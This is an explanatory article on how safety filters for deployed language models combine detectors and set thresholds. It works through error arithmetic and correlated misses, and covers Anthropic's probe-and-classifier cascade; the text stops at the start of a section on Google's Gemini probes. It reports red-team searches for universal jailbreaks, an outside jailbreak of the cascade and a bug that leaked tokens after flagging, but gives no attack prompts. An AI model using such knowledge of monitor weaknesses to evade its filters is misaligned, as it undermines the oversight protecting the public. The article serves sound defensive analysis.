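# Combining detectors and setting thresholds in the safety filters of deployed language models

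## How several detectors produce one decision

Companies that run large language models, such as those behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, use safety filters. A safety filter is software that reads exchanges between users and a model, scores each one for harm, and acts when the score is high enough. The harms are usually narrow and severe, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers also train the model to refuse such requests, but that training alone is too easy to get around, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor.

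Most filters contain more than one detector. A detector is any automatic component that scores or labels an exchange for harm. The operator needs a threshold for each score, above which the system acts, and a rule that combines the scores into one decision. The thresholds and the rule determine how much harm the filter catches and how many innocent users it interrupts.

### What a filter reads and what a flag sets off

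A detector can read the user's prompt before the model responds, only the response, or the whole exchange. Reading the whole exchange matters when a response looks harmless on its own but not alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers used by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that check the response together with the prompt, in small batches as the model writes. An operator can also score an account's history, since requests that look harmless individually may add up to a harmful project.

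Detectors differ most in how much compute they need. A small classifier is a compact model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the exchange with written instructions and answers whether the exchange breaks the rules. It is flexible but needs a lot of compute, and in the form Kramár and colleagues use, it returns a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe needs almost no extra compute because the model already produces these numbers.

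A flag can block the response, pass the request to a weaker model, send the exchange to a detector that uses more compute, queue it for human review, or only be logged. A needless escalation to another detector wastes a little computing time, while a needless block leaves a user without an answer. The same detector can therefore sensibly have a low threshold for escalation and a high one for blocking.

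### Measuring one detector

If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 0.01%. Detector A's recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, is 80%, so it catches 80 of the 100. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is 0.1%, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless exchanges.

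The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that a detector flags, harmful or not. For A it is 0.108%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful, here 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, rewrite this in odds, which makes the effect of the base rate easier to see. The odds that a flagged exchange is harmful equal the odds before the flag multiplied by r/f. Detector A's r/f is 800, which is very strong by most standards. But the odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999, so the detector still raises about twelve false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches.

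In real traffic, nobody knows which 100 exchanges are harmful. The flag rate is the only one of these numbers that an operator can read directly from the logs, and at such a low base rate it nearly equals the false positive rate. Measuring precision requires people to review the flagged exchanges. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a set of exchanges already known to be harmful.

### Moving the threshold

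A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. When the threshold is higher than any score, the detector flags nothing and the point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold comes down, the curve first climbs steeply, because the highest scores belong mostly to harmful exchanges. It then flattens as each further step down picks up fewer harmful exchanges and more harmless ones, until it reaches the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

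A safety filter operates at the far left edge of that graph, since one percentage point of false positives in the example means 10,000 interrupted users. Some textbook ways of picking a threshold are therefore unsuitable. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers for toxic text at two thresholds. One maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The other is the lowest score that any harmful example in the evaluation set received, which keeps recall on that set perfect. For one classifier, the choice of threshold changed the certified coverage, a mathematical estimate of how much of the harmful region the classifier flags, from 55% to 100%.

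Youden's J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate. In the running example, a point of recall is one harmful exchange, while a point of false positive rate is 9,999 harmless ones. A setting with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would score 0.93 on Youden's J, compared with 0.80 for detector A, but it would raise about 20,000 false alarms to catch 15 more harmful exchanges than A.

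Filter builders often fix the false positive rate first and accept whatever recall results. They score a sample of exchanges, called the calibration set, and set the threshold so that only one harmless exchange in a thousand scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues did this at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The sample has to be large because even with 10,000 harmless exchanges, only about ten score above the threshold, and chance alone will shift that count by about three.

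The false-positive rate also depends as much on the traffic as on the detector. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, then tested it on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Of these, 26 went unanswered with the probe in place, compared with 8 when the model had no safeguard.

### Any, all, or one after the other

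Now add detector B, with a recall of 70% and the same false positive rate of 0.1%. Write a and b for the two recalls, and f and g for the two false positive rates. The simplest rule flags an exchange if any detector fires:

recall = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

A harmful exchange goes unflagged only if both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so recall rises to 94%. The number of false alarms is nearly the sum of the two detectors' counts, about 2,000, and precision drops to 4.5%.

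The opposite rule flags only if all detectors fire:

recall = a × b

false positive rate = f × g

Recall falls to 56%, but the false positive rate is now one in a million. The filter raises about one false alarm, and 98% of its flags are right.

These formulas assume that the detectors err independently among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones. For example, B must catch 70% of the harmful exchanges that A missed and 70% of those that A caught. Likewise, B's false alarm rate on harmless exchanges must be the same whether or not A raised a false alarm. Two good detectors will still agree often, since both respond to harm. The assumption is also common in medicine. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the same formulas for combining diagnostic tests.

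A cascade is an arrangement in which a cheap detector sees everything and passes only some exchanges to a costlier one. If the second detector then has the final word, an exchange needs both to fire, so the "all fire" formulas apply:

recall = a × (recall of B among the harmful exchanges that A passes on)

false positive rate = f × (false positive rate of B among the harmless exchanges that A passes on)

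Running the detectors in sequence saves computation under the "all fire" rule, because B reads only the 1,080 of the 1,000,000 exchanges that A flags. The "any fires" rule can also run in sequence, with B reading only what A did not flag, but that is still nearly everything. Böttcher and colleagues show that at low base rates the "all fire" sequence saves more tests and gives higher precision.

Because the first detector, A, only escalates exchanges to B, its threshold can be much lower, which raises the cascade's recall above 56%. Suppose A now passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. B then reads about 50,000 exchanges, a twentieth of the traffic, and if the two detectors err independently, the cascade catches 69 harmful exchanges with 50 false alarms. B causes nearly all the remaining misses, and its threshold can also be lowered because the total number of false alarms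 is still far below 1,000. Google's variant uses two thresholds on the first detector, which decides the clear cases at both ends of its score range and defers only those in the middle.

| Rule, with independent errors | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| B alone | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Any fires | 94 | 2,000 | 4.5% |
| All fire | 56 | 1 | 98% |
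| Cascade with A's threshold lowered | 69 | 50 | 58% |

### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

In this table, "any fires" catches 14 more exchanges than A alone, but it also raises twice as many false alarms. The comparison is unfair because A could also have caught more if its operator had allowed it 2,000 false alarms.

Combining a strong test with a weak one can produce more errors than using the strong test alone. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shows this for tests of identity, such as fingerprints and voice, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*. In his example, the weak test wrongly accepts one impostor in 100 and wrongly rejects one genuine person in 100, while the strong test makes each error once in 1,000. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine people, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the tests with either the "any" or the "all" rule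 raises the total to 1,100, because one kind of error nearly disappears but the other becomes more common than with the weak test alone. The combination outperforms the strong test only after someone adjusts the weak test's threshold to suit the rule.

How much B adds at an equal number of false alarms depends on how the scores are distributed. A standard simplification is to assume that each detector's scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread for harmful and harmless exchanges but a higher centre for harmful ones. Fitted to A's two rates, that model gives A alone a recall of 85% at 2,000 false alarms, so B adds nine exchanges at that level rather than the 14 implied by the table. Tightening both detectors to a false-alarm rate of 0.05% instead holds the total at 1,000, and "any fires" then catches 90 exchanges, against 80 for A alone. B is worth having by either measure, but the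 raw table shows neither figure. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate single classifiers, pairs and cascades to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat before comparing how many attacks get through.

### Weighted sums and the likelihood ratio

The rules so far reduce each detector to a yes or a no before combining them. An ensemble merges the scores first and applies one threshold to the result:

combined score = w × (score of A) + (1 − w) × (score of B); flag if it exceeds t

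Filters usually combine detectors' scores as logits, the logarithms of the odds that each detector assigns to harm. Anthropic's production filter, for instance, gives its probe a weight of 0.55 and its classifier 0.45 on exchanges that reach both.

In the bell-curve model with independent errors, a weighted sum with nearly equal weights catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges at 1,000 false alarms, while "any fires" catches 90 at the same number of false alarms. The difference comes from exchanges on which both scores are fairly high but neither reaches its own threshold, because a yes-or-no rule ignores how close each score came.

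Classical detection theory has an answer to what the best possible rule would be. For a set of scores s, compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(s) = (probability of s among harmful exchanges) / (probability of s among harmless exchanges)

and flag whenever Λ(s) exceeds a cut-off. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher recall. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) restates the result for systems that must decide when to withhold an answer, and adds that any score which rises and falls with the ratio does equally well.

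For n yes-or-no detectors, the ratio takes at most 2ⁿ values, as *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) describes for sensor networks. If A and B are independent, the ratio is 560,000 when both fire, 240 when only A fires, 140 when only B fires and 0.06 when neither does. With a cut-off between 240 and 560,000, the optimal rule is to flag only when both fire ("all"). Between 140 and 240, it is to flag whenever A fires ("A alone"), and between 0.06 and 140, it is to flag when either fires ("any"). No cut-off makes "B alone" optimal. Böttcher and colleagues reach the same short list for two medical tests: "all", "any" and one of the single tests.

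The ratios also show that a flag from only one detector is weak evidence of harm. Of the exchanges that B flags and A does not, 14 are harmful and about 1,000 are harmless. Under "any fires", B therefore brings about 71 false alarms for each extra harmful exchange it catches, compared with between 12 and 13 per catch for A.

If the detectors err independently, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of their separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their log-ratios. Adding well-calibrated log-ratios is therefore optimal in that case. Weighting the detectors unequally in the sum can correct for one whose scores run too high or too low, and partly for detectors that overlap.

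The ideal rule is hard to apply because it needs the probability of each combination of scores in both groups, which the theorem takes as given. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) calls such situations "ideal", and *Know When to Abstain* says that in practice one has to approximate. Ten yes-or-no detectors already produce 1,024 patterns, and an operator's 100 known harmful exchanges can cover at most 100 of them. Continuous scores produce even more combinations. A good reason to settle for a weighted sum is that it needs only one weight per detector, which a modest data set can support.

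### When detectors miss the same exchanges

Independence is the weakest point in all this arithmetic. If m and n are the shares of harmful exchanges that A and B miss, the share that both miss is

mn + ρ√(m(1 − m)n(1 − n)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed build their study on this identity. They observe that the security literature recommends stacking safeguards on the premise that ρ is zero or close to it, and that nobody had measured it for any pair.

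In the example, A's miss rate m is 0.2 and B's miss rate n is 0.3. The recall of "any fires" drops from 94% at ρ = 0 to 89% at ρ = 0.25 and 85% at ρ = 0.5. It can't fall below 80%, because the exchanges that both detectors miss can't outnumber those that A misses. At that limit ρ reaches its maximum of about 0.76, and B misses every exchange that A misses, so it adds no catches. If it still adds its 1,000 false alarms, the pair catches 80 exchanges with 2,000 false alarms, while A alone with a lower threshold would catch 85.

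Overlap has the opposite effect on the "all fire" rule, raising its recall from 56% towards 70% because the detectors catch more of the same exchanges. But a correlation of only 0.1 among the false alarms increases their number from one to about 100, which cuts precision from 98% to 36% if recall stays at 56%. Overlap also makes weighted sums less effective. In the bell-curve model, the best weighted sum catches 99 exchanges when the scores are independent within each group, 90 when they correlate at 0.5, and 82 when they correlate at 0.8, compared with 80 for A alone.

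*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test had a sensitivity, the medical word for recall, of 90%. If the two tests' errors were independent, combining them under the "any" rule would raise this to 99%. The observed figure stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. The data included only ten cancers, so the true value could be well above or below 90%. The evidence is firmer for the 1,299 patients without cancer, of whom 86% tested negative twice, compared with the 81% expected under independence.

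Two prompts to the same language model share its training and blind spots, so Noumi and colleagues call such a pair "one detector with extra latency". In their analysis, a second stage multiplies the first stage's r/f (the rate of flagging successful attacks divided by the rate of flagging failed ones) if the two stages make independent errors. For example, a crude scorer that flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones has a precision of 14% when 5% of attacks succeed. Adding an independent second judge raises precision to 57%. The more the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes, the closer its multiplier gets to 1 and the smaller the gain. These calculations use assumed rates, so they show the mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

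Measurements suggest that language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even across companies. Adding a better model from another vendor therefore may not fix a filter's errors.

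Using detectors with different designs does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) paired ordinary language models with "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed answers and write no text. On one decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected under independence. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Cascades from the cheap judge to the expensive one beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers. The cascades did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. The task was grading text against a rubric, so the exact numbers will not carry over to harm detection, but the problem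 has the same structure.

Combining a probe with a classifier is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. The probe uses different evidence from the classifiers because it reads the protected model's internal state instead of text, whereas two prompts to one model lack this difference.

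False alarms overlap too, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate down under "any fires". Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards one at a time on their 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard refused 60 of the prompts, compared with the 81 expected if refusals had been independent. With all seven running together, however, 83 prompts went unanswered, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. One of the seven added instructions to the model and another rewrote the prompt, so they changed what the rest had to read. Formulas for combining rates cover only components that score without altering the conversation, so an operator has to test the assembled filter if any component does alter it.

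### Recording every score

To measure how much detectors really overlap, an operator has to run all of them on the same exchanges and keep every score, not just the final decision. Operators usually do this in one of two ways. In shadow deployment, they run a detector on live traffic and record its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic tested its production filter this way for a month. In replay, they run a different set of detectors or thresholds over stored traffic to see what it would have flagged. Rao and Callison-Burch did something similar, computing all their cascades from stored verdicts without rerunning any judge. From such records, an operator can count how many known harmful exchanges two detectors both catch, and so measure ρ instead of guessing it.

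A cascade's ordinary logs are not enough for this, because the second detector scores only the exchanges that the first one flags. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from such partial data are generally biased unless the analyst corrects for the selection. One remedy that takes little compute is to send the second detector a small random sample of unflagged traffic as well. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and detector A misses one in five of those, a random sample of 50,000 unflagged exchanges would contain only about one that A had missed.

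## Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic screens exchanges with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the design it published in January 2026, a probe scores every exchange, about one exchange in 18 goes on to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. This design developed from a simpler one published a year earlier that used more compute, and the papers on the two designs give enough numbers to reproduce most of the calculations.

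### The classifiers of January 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design, in which an input classifier read only the prompt and an output classifier read only the response. A flag from either one blocked the exchange (the "any fires" rule). Both were small language models with extra training on synthetic examples, which another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier scored how likely the full response was to turn out harmful, and the response stopped at the first score above the threshold.

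Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They tried many pairs, discarded any that broke one of three limits on refusals, and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set. On WildChat conversations with several turns, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the unguarded model's false positive rate. On single WildChat questions, the system's false positive rate had to stay at or below 5%. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals full of prompts that look harmful, the filter could add at most 5 percentage points. The thresholds have to be chosen together because, under "any fires", both classifiers contribute to the refusals these limits restrict.

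An early prototype heavily favored robustness over a low refusal rate and blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing that prototype for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. No submission produced even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. The improved version, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

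The best-known robustness result and the best-known refusal rate therefore belong to different filters. The 0.38% refusal rate is also for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. With the broader constitution from the red-teaming, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Only 19 of the 5,000 conversations make up that 0.38%, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.2% to 0.55%.

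The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of production traffic, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. Both classifiers came from the same small model, and the estimate assumed that each text passes through its classifier once, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. Any design that sends every prompt through a second language model will have a similar cost.

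### Reading prompt and response together

Separate input and output classifiers miss harm that is apparent only when the prompt and response are read together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then the prompt together with the response as it is generated. The existing input classifier did this well without further training.

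The change increased the filter's compute use by half. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, replaced the even smaller model that had checked responses. Cunningham and colleagues also simplified the refusal budget to a single number, 0.1% of WildChat.

### A first stage that only escalates

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a lighter exchange classifier runs first and a stronger one makes the decision. OpenAI also uses a light first stage, but it checks for a sensitive topic rather than an attempted jailbreak.

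Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold by recall, low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing that much traffic would be unworkable, but escalating it only uses more computing time. They set the second threshold by the refusal budget, which allowed the second classifier, on its own, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

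How much computing time follows from a formula in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*:

total cost = (cost of stage one) + f × (cost of stage two)

where f is the share of traffic that stage one passes on. Take the cost of running the second-stage classifier on one exchange as 1. The first-stage classifier is about a third as costly, and f is 0.10, so the total is 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

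By this arithmetic, the cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything, by a factor of 2.3. The reported saving over the older exchange classifier is larger, a factor of 5.4, because the new second stage ran on an updated model with more efficient software and by itself used about a third of the compute. Multiplying the two savings should give a factor of nearly 7, so either rounding explains the difference or the assembled system loses part of the saving.

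The formula also shows that tuning the first threshold could not save much more compute. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut the total by only 12%, and even with no escalation the total could not fall below 0.333, so further savings had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than its stronger detector alone. They attribute this to errors that the two detectors don't share, since a weak first detector with a low threshold screens out many of the strong detector's false alarms but few of its correct detections. However, they measured the gain on a fixed test set and warn that it may not hold when attackers deliberately target the first stage.

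### The probe

The first stage of the final design is a probe that computes a logit for each token as a learned weighted sum of the activations from every layer of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much compute this takes with Gemma, Google's family of open models. A probe using every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

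A filter that can stop a response at any token gives a harmless response hundreds of chances to cross the threshold by accident. During training, the probe's logits are therefore averages over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores +10 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is −3.1 and nothing happens, while 16 tokens at +3 in a row average +3. In use, the system keeps a running average instead:

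new average = α × (logit of this token) + (1 − α) × (old average)

This has a similar effect and requires the system to remember only one number between tokens.

Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share the same harmless opening, with only one becoming harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit, so a token at −4 counts about a three-thousandth as much as a token at +4. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This suits a filter that ends the response after a single high score. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the share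 of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

The test set held about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. With all detectors set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe alone let fewer attacks through than the small first-stage classifier of the earlier cascade, and nearly as few as the second-stage classifier, which came from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The refusal rate on general conversation does not show this problem, because scientists make up a small part of the sample but could receive a large share of the refusals. The 2025 classifiers had the same weakness, as their extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in traffic as a whole.

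The probe uses almost no compute as stage one. In production it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This reduction by a factor of 7.9 is in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Multiplied by the earlier factor of 5.4, it gives their fortyfold saving over the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the total at roughly 1% of the guarded model's own compute.

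The paper also mentions a hundredfold saving in its offline analysis, comparing the cascade with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange. A saving that large implies escalating about 1% of exchanges. At the production escalation rate of 5.5%, the saving would be about 18-fold.

### The combined score

In the earlier cascade, the second classifier decided alone. In the final design, the probe's score still counts after escalation:

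final score = 0.55 × (probe logit) + 0.45 × (classifier logit)

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 1, equivalent to a 73% probability of harm, and that this is enough to escalate it. If the classifier returns a logit of 4 (98%), the final score is 2.35, or 91%. If the classifier returns −4 (2%), the final score is −1.25, or 22%. The system blocks the exchange if the final score is higher than a second threshold.

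The probe thus affects the result twice. In the first stage, an exchange that scores below the escalation threshold never reaches the classifier, so the filter's recall can't exceed the probe's recall at that threshold, however good the classifier is. The low threshold keeps this limit high. Of a million exchanges in production, about 55,000 went to the classifier and 500 ended in a flag, or 110 escalations per flag.

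Keeping the probe's score makes sense only if it adds information that the classifier's score lacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by pairing detectors on the same 7,000 red-team exchanges, with every pair set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe paired with the Haiku 4.5 classifier missed the fewest attacks. It did better than a pair of text classifiers that costs more to run. Those two classifiers together were only modestly better than either one alone.

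For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the same exchanges they used to report results. This makes every pair look better than it is, though probably only slightly, because they chose just one number using thousands of exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the pair combining the probe and the Haiku classifier. The production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also close to equal.

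It matters more that the exchanges come from past attacks, in which nobody was trying to defeat this combination. If the attackers were working against text classifiers, as seems likely, the records contain many attacks that succeed against text classifiers in particular, and a different type of detector will look good on them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own earlier test, and noted that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked.

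The lower correlation between probe and classifier scores, the other sign of more independent errors, is open to the same objection. It is also an indirect measure. Cunningham and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two detectors' scores rank the attack attempts. It counts all attempts equally, including those that both detectors score far above any threshold. The ρ that determines a combination's recall concerns only which exchanges each detector misses. Attacks succeed less often against the pair at a fixed refusal rate, which is better evidence that the two detectors complement each other.

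### What a 0.1% budget became in production

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, from their own version of the 2025 design to the final one:

| System | Model it guarded | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
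| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first three systems had the same budget of 0.1% on WildChat, or 1,000 refusals per million exchanges. In their first week on production traffic, they refused about 730, 380 and 360 per million. The cascade fell below its budget partly because the budget applied only to the second classifier, and adding a first stage can only reduce the number of flags. That doesn't explain the exchange classifier's rate, which was almost the same.

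The most likely cause is that people send Claude different prompts from those in WildChat. Prompts in the 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged more than 19,000 tokens, which suggests long documents or long conversation histories. An operator could correct for the gap if it were known and constant, but production refusals were 73% of the WildChat figure for one design and 38% for another. The two designs guarded different models at different times, so some of that difference may come from the users rather than the detectors.

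All three gaps meant fewer refusals than planned. But if Anthropic was really willing to refuse 0.1% of traffic, the exchange classifier used less than 40% of that allowance, and a lower threshold would have caught more harmful exchanges. On other traffic, the error could just as easily lead to more refusals than planned.

Before relying on the final system, Anthropic ran it in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. This rate is a sounder basis for setting a threshold than one from WildChat, though it isn't quite the same measurement as the other three. Users don't see refusals in shadow mode, so they don't reword blocked questions and send them again. Those retries can add flags once a filter is live.

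Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Both descriptions are overstated because the shadow deployment counted flags on all traffic, including harmful exchanges. With the running example's base rate of 0.01% and recall of 80%, 80 of the 500 flags per million exchanges would be correct, which leaves a false positive rate of 0.042%. If harmful exchanges were more common, most of the flags could be correct. The 0.05% is therefore only an upper limit on the false positive rate. A low flag rate also doesn't show that a filter is good, since a filter can flag less by missing more harmful exchanges.

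The 87% reduction compares the final system's 0.050% refusal rate with an older figure of 0.38%, which measured the increase in refusals over an unguarded model. The older figure came from a small sample and a chemical-weapons filter with looser limits. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the 2025 design, with thresholds set to the 0.1% budget, refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rates of the two designs in between. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore came before the probe was added, through changes that include the tighter budget. The probe's clearest contribution is the reduction in compute.

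### How much the red-teaming can show

A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A language model graded the answers against checklists. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one such vulnerability in the final system, and it took its finder 30 hours. No attack on that system drew answers to all eight questions, but four attacks on the 2025 design did, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

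The final system's rate is based on only one vulnerability. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, and the upper end is higher than the measured rate of the 2025 design. If the final system and the 2025 design were equally easy to break, a difference at least this favourable to the final system would arise by chance about one time in seven. The same probability is one in four for the exchange classifier compared with the 2025 design, and one in two for the final system compared with the cascade before it.

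Pooling the three newer systems makes the comparison with the 2025 design more reliable. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. These calculations all treat each discovery as independent, which overstates the evidence because one skilled person can find several. The counts support the view that reading the prompt and response together helped, but they can't be used to rank the three newer designs.

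The four systems used three different Claude models, so the filter was not the only thing that changed between them. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, and the 2025 results support them. On a sample of red-team prompts, the model's own refusal training cut attack success only from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. That was an older model, though, and a newer one that refuses more on its own would make any filter in front of it look better.

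The red-teaming rules also changed, starting with the cascade. Four of the eight questions were new, the top reward rose to $35,000, and attacks that worked on fewer questions earned less. Attackers also received sample questions with their grading checklists, which improved their reports. Lower rewards for partial successes would tend to reduce the number of vulnerabilities reported, and better guidance would tend to raise it, so the net effect is unclear.

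The strongest reason for caution is that experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, though it took considerable effort and automated tools, while no participant in the programme found one. The rate per thousand queries depends on who is making the queries. In August 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing about the company's latest risk report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

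### Changes since the shadow deployment

The published thresholds and weights describe the filter as it stood in December 2025. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that it has repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper to run, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty programme before deploying a significant change. The probe must also be retrained for each new Claude model, because it works on the internal numbers of one particular model. For Claude Fable 5.1, a later model with stronger cyber skills, Anthropic accepted more blocking of harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

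According to the February report, Anthropic had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against these filters since May 2025. Its bounty programme and outside testers had found some privately, and fixing them took longer than the company had hoped.

Anthropic had also cut back on one of the few ways to estimate how much harm a filter misses among real users. In May 2025 it planned to run more powerful classifiers offline, over traffic that had already passed through, to look for jailbreaks that the live filter had missed. By February 2026 it had de-emphasised this because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". Without this check, the evidence on recall comes mainly from people Anthropic invites to attack the system.

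Anthropic now also checks for faults outside the detectors by sending identical test prompts to Claude on its own service, on Amazon's cloud and on Google's, and verifying that all three block the same content. One such fault occurred in the 2025 red-teaming, when a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, so for a while the threshold made little difference.

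## Google's probe and Gemini: choosing thresholds by weighing errors

Anthropic fixed the share of traffic it was willing to refuse and looked for the most accurate filter within that limit. Google's researchers instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. Kramár and colleagues used this method in January 2026 to develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

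The study scored users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models at the time, but not the model's responses. Cyber misuse is hard to filter because requests for help with attacks closely resemble requests for help with defence, and both resemble everyday programming.

### Nine collections of prompts

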